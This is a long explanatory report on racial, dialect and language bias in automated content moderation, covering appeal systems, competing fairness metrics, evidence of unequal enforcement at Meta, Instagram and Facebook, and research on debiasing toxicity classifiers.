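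Many people don't know that they can appeal. Durani, Koirala and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of User Behaviour and Awareness of Meta's Content Moderation in India*, surveyed 299 users of Meta's apps. More than 60% didn't know they could ask Meta to review its decision on content they had reported, and 64.5% didn't know they could appeal to the Oversight Board after Meta's own process. Only 15.1% knew about both steps. The sample is small, and most of the questions were about reporting other people's posts, so people who have lost a post of their own may be better informed.

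The Oversight Board received 558,235 cases in 2024. Users in the United States and Canada submitted 33% of them, those in Central and South Asia 7%, and those in Sub-Saharan Africa 3%. These shares aren't adjusted for how many people use Meta's apps in each region, and they can't show whether speakers of African American English appeal less often than other Americans. The Board issued 65 decisions that year, so the outcome for nearly everyone depends on Meta's own process.

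Making appeals harder also reduces their number. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system on Reddit that requires users to put in more effort before a volunteer moderator sees their appeal. Moderators reviewed only 30% of the appeals, and people whose appeals were toxic were more likely to give up. The researchers leave open whether the extra effort does more harm to marginalised users. They measured toxicity with Perspective, which has trouble with dialect and reclaimed slurs. If it misread some sincere appeals as toxic, the system would appear to work better than it did.

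A moderator who reviews an appeal may confirm the classifier's mistake if they know no more about the dialect than the workers who labelled the training data. The Oversight Board reports that people who appeal against a removal for hate speech can now give Meta additional context. This could help because, for a reclaimed slur, the missing context is often who the speaker is.

In the EU, users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Between April 2025 and March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed nearly 600 removed posts and disagreed with the platform about 52% of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The share was 45% for hate speech and 43% for harassment. Like the platforms' own appeal figures, these aren't error rates for removals in general.

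Owners of suspended accounts did much worse. They sent the Appeals Centre more than 14,000 requests, of which over 5,000 were within its scope. It decided fewer than 150 after seeing the content, because the platforms usually failed to supply it, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those cases. In most of the other decided cases it ruled for the user by default, but its rulings don't bind the platforms. Its forms are available in seven languages, although the disputed post can be in most languages spoken in the EU. One user who succeeded was in Romania, whose language isn't among the seven. TikTok had suspended the account for hate speech. The Appeals Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone, and TikTok accepted its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike.

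### What people lose in the meantime

The Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute. Someone who earns money from an account may lose two months' income in that time, and a post about a protest is of little use by then. In a follow-up survey by Haimson and colleagues, 11 of 100 Black participants described losing posts about racial justice or racism.

For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 TikTok users in Britain, only 45 of whom were Black. Marginalised users often felt that the platform had censored posts that broke no rule. The researchers distinguish lost income from a less tangible harm, in which people come to believe that the platform doesn't want people like them to be seen. The survey measured users' beliefs, and its questions gave low view counts as a possible sign of suppression,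 though videos can get few views for many reasons.

Some people respond by changing what they post. LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) reports Carolina Are's survey of 100 pole-dancing creators about Instagram's notices that it had stopped recommending their posts. For 72% of them, being able to appeal had not improved the experience, and some said Instagram flagged the same content again after they won an appeal. Many had lost earnings and begun to censor themselves. Pole dancers are a special case, and the penalties mostly concerned nudity, not language. But Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* also describes barriers that activists, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users face when they appeal on Instagram and TikTok.

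Self-censorship makes the problem harder to measure. If people stop using their dialect on a platform because their posts were removed, wrongful removals fall and the classifier appears to have improved.

An appeals process may not restore trust either. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several ways to appeal automated moderation decisions in a large online experiment. None made the decisions seem fairer to users than having no appeal.

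### Which gap counts as discrimination?

Platforms tend to publish precision, and it can lead to the opposite conclusion from the false positive rates compared so far, even for the same system.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines fairness in two ways. "Equalized odds" requires the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. "Equal opportunity" is weaker, requiring only that people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to. In moderation, the good outcome is that a post stays up, and the people who deserve it are those whose posts are harmless, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Sap and colleagues applied it this way and concluded that their classifiers had a discriminatory impact.

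Equal precision is the rival standard. It requires that a flagged post be equally likely to be abusive whichever group its author belongs to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that connects the two:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × catch rate

Here p is the base rate, and the catch rate is the share of abusive posts that the classifier catches. If two groups have the same precision and catch rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

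Suppose that Group A and Group B each write a million posts, that 1% of Group A's posts and 2% of Group B's are abusive, and that the classifier catches 80% of the abuse in both groups with a precision of 50%. It catches 8,000 abusive posts in Group A and 16,000 in Group B. Half the posts it flags are harmless, so it also flags 8,000 harmless posts in Group A and 16,000 in Group B. Members of Group B who post nothing abusive are therefore twice as likely to have a post flagged, even though precision is the same for both groups. The table adds the two other ways of setting up the system for Group B.

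| | Precision | Abuse caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Group B, unequal false positive rate | 50% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Group B, unequal catch rate | 50% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Group B, unequal precision | 67% | 80% | 0.8% |

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. COMPAS's developer replied that a high score was equally reliable for both races. Each was right by the measure it used. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so no system whose high scores were equally reliable for both groups could also have had equal false positive and false negative rates.

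Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions: a score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of abuse in each group, harmless posts should have the same average score in each group, and abusive posts should also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the classifier with moderators wouldn't avoid the trade-off.

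There is a reasonable case for each standard. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things in two groups, whoever uses it has a reason to treat the groups differently. But a woman who writes only harmless posts shouldn't face a higher risk of removal because other members of her group are abusive. Chouldechova shows that when a high score leads straight to a penalty, the ratio of two groups' false positive rates is how many times more likely an innocent member of one group is to be penalized than an innocent member of the other. Automated removal works this way, so equal false positive rates seem the better test of it. However, platforms could equalize the rates by wrongly removing more posts from everybody else or by catching less of the abuse in Group B, so the rates also need to be low, and the catch rates need to be reported beside them.

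The name "equal opportunity" can also mislead, because a developer who treats "abusive" as the outcome of interest will read it as requiring equal catch rates. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that a system can have equal catch rates and equal precision despite unequal base rates, but only if its false positive rates differ. The second row of the table describes such a system, which would pass an audit for equal opportunity in the developer's sense while flagging harmless posts by Group B twice as often.

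These theorems justify a gap only if the base rates really differ. If dialect writers and other users are equally abusive, as Sap and colleagues assumed, a classifier can mathematically treat both groups equally on every measure. In this section's first example, the base rates were equal, but the classifier had a higher false positive rate and lower precision for dialect writers, so it was unfair by both standards.

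Nobody has reliable base rates of abuse for different dialects, because the estimates come from labels, and labellers mark harmless posts in African American English as offensive. Chouldechova raised the same problem with crime data, which record who was caught and not who reoffended. Suppose Group B consists of dialect writers, and half of their 20,000 "abusive" posts are harmless ones that the labellers misread. The true base rate is then 1%, the same as Group A's. If half of the 16,000 posts that the classifier seemed to catch were also misread, it has flagged 24,000 of the group's harmless posts, or 2.4%, three times Group A's rate. Its true precision is 25%, half of Group A's. An audit that relied on the same labellers would still show 50% precision for both groups, and the gap in false positives would appear to come from a difference in behaviour that doesn't exist.

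## What is known about unequal enforcement on real platforms?

Platforms publish almost no enforcement figures by user group, so outsiders rely on leaked documents, employees who spoke to reporters, user surveys, and a review that Meta commissioned. These sources are good evidence that enforcement has been unequal, but much weaker evidence of how much of the inequality came from classifiers. None of them measures how writing in African American English affects enforcement.

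### The Instagram account study

In mid-2019, Instagram was preparing to change the rules its software used to disable accounts for bullying and other violations. Researchers at its owner, Facebook (now Meta), studied the proposed rules and found that US users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to have their accounts automatically disabled than users whose activity suggested they were white. Two employees and one former employee described the study to NBC News in 2020, on condition of anonymity.

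The researchers say they expected the finding to stop the change, but managers told them not to share it with colleagues and to stop researching racial bias in the account system. Instagram then launched a slightly different version of the rules and didn't let the researchers test it. The 50% figure is for the proposed rules, and nobody outside the company knows whether the version that went live was better or worse. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, which summarises the report, reads as if Instagram had introduced the system the researchers tested.

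Facebook didn't deny that it had told some researchers to stop, but said their method was flawed. Alex Schultz, its vice president of growth and analytics, told The Hill that the company hadn't "ignored research" and had set additional standards for analysing bias.

The researchers had no record of users' race, so they used "multicultural affinity", a category that Facebook had built for advertisers. This was a weakness in the method, because the category sorted people by whether their behaviour on the site suggested an affinity for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people, which isn't the same as belonging to one of these groups. Facebook was partly responsible, since four people told NBC News that the company didn't let researchers ask users about their race.

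A crude proxy for race often makes a gap in enforcement look smaller than it is. Suppose Black users lose their accounts twice as often as white users, and a fifth of the people in the African American affinity group are white. Researchers would measure a ratio of 1.8 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) instead of 2. But this assumes that the misclassified white users lose accounts as often as other white users do. If posting a lot about race both puts people in the affinity group and attracts complaints, the proxy could exaggerate the gap.

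The study is still the most direct evidence available because it used Instagram's own data and looked at accounts instead of test sentences. But neither Facebook nor the employees published the study, its sample size or the underlying rates. A 50% gap could mean that 3 accounts in 10,000 were disabled instead of 2, or 3 in 100 instead of 2. The figure also covers all automatic removals, not just false positives, and the employees didn't say how many of these users had broken no rule. Later works that repeat the figure, including the paper by Haimson and colleagues, add no evidence.

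### Whom Facebook's hate speech software protected

In November 2021, the Washington Post reported on internal documents about the software that Facebook used to delete hate speech before anyone saw it. According to the article, which the Press Herald reprinted, the software detected comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. One document from April 2020 said that roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men, though the period covered is unclear.

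The researchers gave three reasons. Facebook's rules treated attacks on every race and gender alike, so "men are pigs" broke them just as an attack on Black people did. The software also concentrated on common, mild comments and neglected rarer, worse ones. Finally, Facebook had decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it couldn't easily tell when members of a community were using them in a friendly way.

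That last decision matters for the laboratory results on reclaimed slurs because Facebook, at least at that time, didn't let its software act on many such words. This presumably kept some harmless posts online, but also more posts that used slurs as insults.

In 2019, the researchers asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate 75 examples of hate speech to find out which did the most harm. Five of the ten posts that users rated worst attacked Black people, and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives the team visited in Southern states gave similar answers.

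In December 2019 the team proposed that the software should automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone, and moderators would still review whatever users reported. The team hoped to add other vulnerable groups after retraining the software.

Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, and other executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. They objected that it protected too few groups and would end the automatic deletion of attacks on women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned of a backlash from "conservative partners". The executives did agree to stop automatically deleting comments about white people, men and Americans.

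Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior or expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The example about women fits the proposal as the Post described it, but the one about multiracial people doesn't, because they were among the five groups.

These documents are stronger evidence than the Instagram account because reporters saw some of them. But they show whom the software protected, while a false positive rate for minority speakers depends on who wrote the posts. The two can overlap, since someone who writes angrily about racism may say something harsh about white people. Black users had complained for years that Facebook took down posts about racism as hate speech and blocked their accounts. But the documents don't show how many of the removed comments came from Black users.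 And if a comment such as "men are pigs" broke the rules of the time, the software was right to flag it, and any unfairness was in the rules.

The 90% share also doesn't prove that the software was worse at recognising attacks on minorities. If comments about men and white people were far more common than other attacks, they would dominate the removals even if the software caught every kind equally well. A July 2019 chart, also obtained by NBC News, is better evidence. Attacks on white people made up a larger share of the software's removals than of users' reports, while attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people made up a smaller share. Users' reports are an imperfect measure, but the comparison suggests that the software missed some of the posts that bothered people most.

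### Meta's promise to study race

Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, said that when civil rights leaders complained about unequal moderation, Facebook staff would ask whether they had data. Only Facebook could have collected such data. The civil rights auditors Facebook hired in 2018 didn't hear about the hate speech research either. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, said Facebook told her that it didn't record which groups hate speech attacked.

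In *Equity updates* (2021), Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth reported that their team at Instagram was auditing the technology behind automated enforcement, recommendations and ranking. From conversations with users, they concluded that complaints about unfair treatment were often tied to technical faults, confusion about enforcement, or a perception that the rules ignored cultural differences. They published no error rates that would show how many complaints were justified.

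That November, Meta promised to study whether its platforms treated users differently by race. In MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*, Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, said that the company couldn't answer the question without data on users' race. Meta planned to estimate race from ZIP codes and last names and to combine these estimates with surveys in which people stated their race or ethnicity. This method should work better than the advertising categories, because neither a name nor an address depends on what someone posts. It would still misclassify some individuals, but it could produce usable averages for large groups.

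Meta's 2026 enforcement reports give worldwide precision figures for each app, but Meta does not break them down by race. In 2022, the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) recommended that Meta track how much hateful content attacks each protected group. In its final response, Meta (2025) said it would take no further action because it lacked the resources and had other priorities. The tracking would have measured under-protection, not false positives, but without it Meta can't easily show whether its software still protects some groups better than others.

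### What users say they lost

Haimson and colleagues studied enforcement from outside the platforms by asking users. Besides the gap in lost accounts between Black and white participants, they found large gaps for transgender and conservative participants. In the past year, 46% of transgender participants had lost a post for reasons they disagreed with, compared with 26% of participants who were neither transgender nor non-binary. For accounts, the figures were 19% and 10%. Among conservatives, 34% had lost posts and 21% had lost accounts, compared with 25% and 10% of political moderates.

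The result for conservatives is a reason not to treat every gap as evidence of error. In a second survey, the researchers asked people who had lost posts or accounts to describe what had happened, and compared the descriptions with the platforms' rules. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 described clearly false posts, many of them about Covid-19, compared with 3 of the 100 Black participants. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 had posts removed as "adult" content although their descriptions suggested that the posts followed the rules. One had posted a selfie with a taped chest, and another had lost videos of cats.

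The researchers concluded that platforms removed conservatives' posts mostly for breaking the rules, while many removals from transgender and Black participants were mistakes or borderline cases. This is plausible, but the researchers never saw the posts and had to judge them from descriptions by people who were unhappy about the removal. They also note that everyone on the team was politically liberal and none was Black.

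The survey contains little direct evidence of errors over dialect or reclaimed slurs. Only 3 of the 207 people in the second survey, two of them Black, described losing a post for a slur they had used about themselves. Six of the 100 Black participants mentioned swearing. These numbers don't show that such errors are rare, because people often don't know why a platform removed a post, and an author may not suspect that a classifier reacted to an ordinary dialect word. Many of the transgender participants' losses involved pictures, which a text classifier wouldn't have judged.

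Participants also attributed about 23% of the removed posts to a volunteer moderator or administrator, and 68% to the platform itself. The platform's human reviewers could have removed some of that 68%, so the survey doesn't isolate automated enforcement.

### Posts about experiencing racism

A field study published in 2024 used real posts from a neighbourhood social network. It compared posts in which people described being targets of racism with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Five widely used moderation tools, some of them language models, disproportionately flagged the posts about racism, as did human users. In a follow-up experiment, people who merely saw a site suppress such posts felt more alienated.

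This is stronger evidence of classifier error than most of the platform documents, because the researchers knew which posts they had compared and could run the same tools on all of them. It also fits the HateCheck result that classifiers often flag sentences quoting hate speech to condemn it. But the researchers ran the tools themselves, and the platform may have removed more or fewer posts than the tools flagged. The effect also concerns a post's subject, not its dialect, so a Black user who describes an insult in formal English could still be flagged. Human review wouldn't necessarily help if people make the same mistake.

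### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most detailed review of enforcement on a real platform covers Meta's moderation of Palestinians and Israelis in May 2021. That month, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to wider violence, including Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Palestinians and their supporters complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta commissioned the independent review from BSR on the Oversight Board's recommendation. BSR interviewed staff and affected people, studied individual cases and examined internal enforcement data.

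BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also detected potential violations in Arabic at a significantly higher rate. BSR attributed much of this higher detection rate to Meta's rules, which incorporate legal duties concerning organisations that the US government lists as terrorist, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also found that Meta left abusive posts up more often in Hebrew than in Arabic, although it wrongly removed some Hebrew posts too.

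Arabic varies greatly between countries, and BSR thought that Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, partly because it is less common. The classifiers were also trained on human reviewers' decisions, and BSR thought they had probably learned the mistakes of reviewers who didn't know the language or culture well enough. Researchers give the same explanation for errors on African American English. However, BSR listed this explanation as a possible cause for Meta to investigate and didn't publish error rates for each dialect.

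According to the review, some users also collected strikes for posts that Meta had removed by mistake, and these strikes made their later posts less visible. Meta cancelled the strikes after a successful appeal, but they stayed in place for people who didn't appeal. Palestinians faced a further disadvantage because violations of Meta's rule on dangerous organisations carry heavier penalties, and the rule made no exception for praising a listed organisation's work in government. Hamas is a listed organisation and governs Gaza, so some ordinary political posts broke the rule.

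In one well-known error, Instagram hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results. The cause was a hashtag blocklist, not a trained classifier. An employee at an outside contractor had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to the blocklist.

BSR found unintentional bias at Meta, meaning neutral rules and processes that affected some people more than others, but no sign that Meta or its staff meant to discriminate. The finding carries some weight because Meta gave BSR internal data that outsiders never see. But BSR published no figures, because the data wasn't good enough for detailed disclosure. Nobody had measured how often posts in each language broke the rules, so BSR couldn't tell how much of the gap in removals was justified.

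Meta says it has carried out 16 of the 21 recommendations. In November 2024 it launched a system that sends potentially violating Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its update gives no error rates from before or after the change. Meta also decided not to prioritise giving users more specific reasons for strikes in the few areas where its notices remain vague.

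### The 77% figure

A leaked figure about Arabic is often repeated as evidence against automated moderation. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press article published by MPR News, cites an internal report saying that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. The report was among the documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to US regulators.

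The 77% figure probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts Facebook flagged as terrorist content were harmless, which would be a precision of 23%. It can hardly be a false positive rate, because flagging 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic conversation from the site. A precision of 23% is very poor, but we can't infer much about the risk to a typical Arabic speaker without knowing how many posts were flagged.

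The sources also disagree about what caused the mistakes. The Associated Press attributes them to human moderators, while York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, attribute them to algorithms for detecting terrorist content. Both could be partly right if software picked out the posts and moderators then confirmed its choices. MPR News also describes filters that produced many false positives, and moderators who sometimes relied on Google Translate. Most of these moderators were Moroccan and had trouble with Arabic's 30 or so dialects.

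Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. Like other appeal figures, this covers only the cases people chose to dispute. Terrorism detection also differs from abuse detection because it looks for support for listed organisations, so neither number gives the error rate of a hate speech classifier.

### What changed in 2026

Meta's move towards language models in 2026 has led to new claims but little new data about minorities. The Meta employees who complained to the Guardian in November about missed nuance said that the problem was worst outside English, that the systems removed legitimate posts, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Two summaries of the report differ on the staff cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI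 moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), by the Bangladeshi news service bdnews24, says that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds.

The employees can see errors that outsiders can't, but they are anonymous, and some may be defending their colleagues' jobs. Neither summary gives an error rate. Their complaint about languages other than English is relevant to minorities in many countries, and it is consistent with the tests in which guard models ranked Arabic and romanised Hindi sentences little better than chance, but it isn't evidence about dialects of English.

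Meta replied that the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations in its latest tests. If both figures describe the same test, the new systems were better at telling violations from harmless posts, because moving only a threshold would have improved one figure and worsened the other.

However, the comparison is with human reviewers, not with the classifiers Meta used before. Meta also hasn't published the number of posts, the languages, the error rates themselves or how it decided which answers were right. The figures are good reason to doubt that human review is always more accurate, but averages don't show whether the new systems are fairer to small groups.

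Meta also admitted several mistakes that autumn. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings coalition, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action on 17 October. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, it said that its security systems had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts. Those systems were looking for suspicious activity, so the incident does not show whether a classifier misread the coalition's words.

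In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts. It also cited comments calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "future prisoner", which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president". A newspaper reported that Meta staff acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

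These incidents show that automatic errors can affect prominent accounts at important moments. They don't show that minorities are affected more often, although the Brazilian dispute raises the same difficulty as the evidence on race, which is that a purely technical error can still affect mostly one side.

Counts by campaign groups have the same limitation. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 (about 18 a month) and 657 in the first half of 2026 (about 110 a month). But these are reports, and the count could rise because more people know about the group or because it searches harder. Calculating a rate would require the number of accounts at risk, and the published totals don't include the owners' race or language, or the share of takedowns that were mistakes.

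### Why the cause is hard to identify

A post usually passes through several stages before an account is disabled, and any stage can produce a gap between groups. The table lists possible causes, with examples from the sources above and the records that would test each cause.

| Possible cause | Example | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Praising Hamas for its work in government broke Meta's rules | Removals under each rule, by group |
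| User reports | Supporters of the Syrian government reported dissidents' posts in large numbers | Who reported each post, and which reports were justified |
| Classifier | Arabic had a hostile speech classifier in 2021 and Hebrew had none | Scores and thresholds for harmless posts, by dialect |
| Human reviewers | Moroccan moderators judged posts in other Arabic dialects | Each reviewer's decisions and the dialects the reviewer knows |
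| Penalties | Wrong strikes stayed on accounts whose owners didn't appeal | Strikes and appeals for each account |
| Behaviour | More conservatives than Black participants described posting false claims | A random sample of all posts, including those left up |

Disparities at different stages of enforcement also multiply. If users report one group's harmless posts 20% more often, and moderators wrongly uphold those reports 25% more often, the group loses 50% more harmless posts (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5), even with no classifier involved. Strike rules can also widen a gap. If an account closes after three strikes and strikes are rare, a group that receives only about 14% more of them will lose roughly 50% more accounts (1.14³ ≈ 1.5). The gap in the 2019 Instagram study could therefore have come from a much smaller difference in flags, if the proposed rules worked in a similar way.

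The effects of reviewers and classifiers are especially hard to separate because classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, and the same reviewers may then judge the posts the classifier flags. Finding errors that both make requires relabeling a sample with the help of people who know the dialect.

Outsiders can't measure whether a platform wrongly removes more posts from some groups than others, because they don't have the removed posts, the classifier's scores or the threshold in force at the time. They also lack the harmless posts that stayed up, which they would need to calculate a false positive rate. A platform has all of these records, or can collect them. It could estimate users' race in the way that Meta proposed in 2021, draw a random sample of posts from each group, and compare how many harmless posts each stage of enforcement removed. It could also test proposed rules on past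 data before launching them, as Facebook's researchers apparently did with Instagram's rules in 2019.

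## Can the error be removed from the classifier?

Researchers have removed some of the error in tests, usually a few percentage points, but some of their repairs also let more abuse through. None of the studies below shows that a repair reduced wrongful removals on a live platform. A developer can change the labels, the choice of training posts, the training procedure, the threshold, or the information the classifier receives about the speaker.

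### New labels

In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, crowd workers who knew a tweet's likely dialect were about nine percentage points less likely to say that a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. A platform could give its labellers that information from the start. Sap and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop would carry over to a classifier's decisions.

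A platform could also hire labellers who speak the dialect. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) read the 17 tweets in African American English that their system had apparently got wrong in one test run, and concluded that the original label was wrong for six of them. For example, labellers had marked a tweet about growing up in the ghetto and "eating cottage cheese 3 times a day" as toxic. Speakers of the dialect would probably have caught that. They would be less help with reclaimed slurs, because the community annotators Chance and colleagues recruited barely agreed with one another.

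The choice of labellers also affects whom a system protects. *Whose Judgments Count?* compares moderator pools in which a group makes up 10% or 90% of the members, and finds that this share affects how well the pool's decisions protect the group from comments it considers toxic.

In 2021, researchers tried a cheaper method that needs no new labellers. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, translate tweets labelled toxic into the majority dialect. For example, "She finna win this damn game" might become "she's about to win this game". If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. A new classifier trained on the corrected labels showed less bias against both African American English and Black authors. The researchers presented this only as a proof of concept, and the method depends heavily on the quality of the translation. If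 the translation softens a threat, the original threat can be relabelled as harmless and used to train the new classifier.

### More harmless examples

Finding abusive tweets without keyword searches takes a lot of labelling. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Twitter, give the company's figures in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*. Twitter drew a random sample of 386,590 tweets, weighted by how often people had seen them, and labellers found 8,175 abusive ones. The company therefore had to label about 47 tweets, with five people reading each, for every abusive one it found.

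Twitter also collected tweets that its current classifier scored highly or that users were likely to report. Nearly a third of these were abusive. But this method collects too few harmless tweets containing the words the classifier already associates with abuse.

Yee and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance. They first searched for words that predicted false positives, and found "gay", "muslim", "racist" and "palestine", as well as reclaimed slurs and "ass" in its grammatical uses. For many of these words, they added random tweets containing the word, equal to half the number of harmless examples already in the training data. This added about 46,000 tweets to the existing 515,000 or so. Dixon and colleagues had used the same idea on Wikipedia comments.

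To measure the effect, the team calculated the probability that an abusive tweet without a given word would score higher than a harmless tweet with it. The difference between the best and worst words shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. The classifier's overall ability to rank abusive tweets above harmless ones barely changed, falling from 0.963 to 0.961. Results improved for some words and got worse for others, and the team couldn't find out why. They called the gains in fairness minimal. The new tweets also went through ordinary labelling, so any bias against African American English or reclaimed slurs would have entered the training data again.

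Kim and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement with balanced training data, but on machine-translated prompts for image generators. Real tweets are evidently harder.

### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Xia and colleagues left the labels alone and changed the training procedure. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an "adversary" uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in African American English. Training goes as follows:

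1. The encoder and the classifier train together on the abuse labels, as usual. The encoder's numbers now contain whatever helps to predict the labels, including signs of the dialect.
2. The encoder stays fixed while the adversary learns to recognise the dialect from the numbers.
3. The adversary stays fixed while the encoder and the classifier train again, this time with two goals. The classifier should still match the abuse labels, and the adversary's estimate for every tweet should move towards 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.
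4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for ten rounds, because the adversary may find signs of the dialect that an earlier round missed.

In step 3, the procedure minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

α × (error on the abuse labels) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's estimate from 0.5)

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which weights hiding the dialect 19 times as heavily as matching the labels. A much larger α led to overfitting, and a value close to zero damaged the classifier.

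The table shows how often the system, trained on the Founta and Davidson collections, wrongly labeled tweets in African American English "abusive" or "offensive". The test tweets came from the same collection and from Blodgett's data, which supplied 20,000 tweets, all of which were assumed to be harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta collection | Same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
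| | Blodgett's data | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson collection | Same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| | Blodgett's data | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped with the Founta collection but not with the Davidson collection. The error rate on Davidson rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, which is only about two more mistakes among 49 tweets, but the larger test showed no improvement either. Nearly all the dialect tweets in the Davidson collection are labeled toxic, so the system had few harmless ones to learn from.

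The system's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each collection. Xia and colleagues didn't report how much abuse in the dialect the system missed or its false positive rate for white-aligned tweets, so their results don't show whether the gap between the dialects narrowed. The system also kept much of the information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points, and with longer training, the system's ability to detect abuse collapsed. Some words are associated with both the dialect and the abuse labels, so removing the information about dialect also removes some of the information the system uses to detect abuse.

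The method was no more effective on a newer model. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in 2020, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) applied it to RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. Training on equal numbers of Founta tweets from each dialect lowered the rate at which the model wrongly labelled African American English tweets abusive only from 8.9% to 8.7%.

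They then also gave both dialects the same mix of labels. The rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, but the share wrongly labelled hateful rose from 1.5% to 4.4%. For white-aligned tweets, that share rose from 2.3% to 5.8%. The model improved on the researchers' fairness measures, partly because it now made more mistakes on white-aligned tweets.

Other training methods have done no better. Halevy and colleagues tested one that penalises the model when its scores are distributed differently for the two dialects. It cut average accuracy on the Founta collection from 94.3% to 82.4%. The researchers who tried relabelling by translation also tested automatic debiasing, but the "debiased" models still flagged dialect disproportionately. Even when a method reduced the bias against the dialect, the model was still just as likely to rate Black authors' tweets as more toxic than white authors' tweets. *Bridging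 Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that debiasing reduced racial bias in 50% of the cases tested on Jigsaw data.

### A second opinion on tweets in the dialect

Halevy and colleagues had more success with a second classifier. A general classifier first checks every tweet. If it flags one, Blodgett's model estimates the dialect, and tweets that are at least 60% likely to be in African American English go to a classifier that the team had adapted to the dialect, whose result is final. Because the second classifier only checks tweets that the general one has flagged, it can only reduce the number of flags on tweets in the dialect.

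With a broad definition of toxicity, the false positive rate for African American English fell from 30.8% to 26.2% on the Davidson collection and from 22.9% to 18.3% on the Founta collection. The test sets contained only about 13 and 17 harmless tweets in the dialect, respectively, so each improvement, averaged over ten training runs, is less than one tweet.

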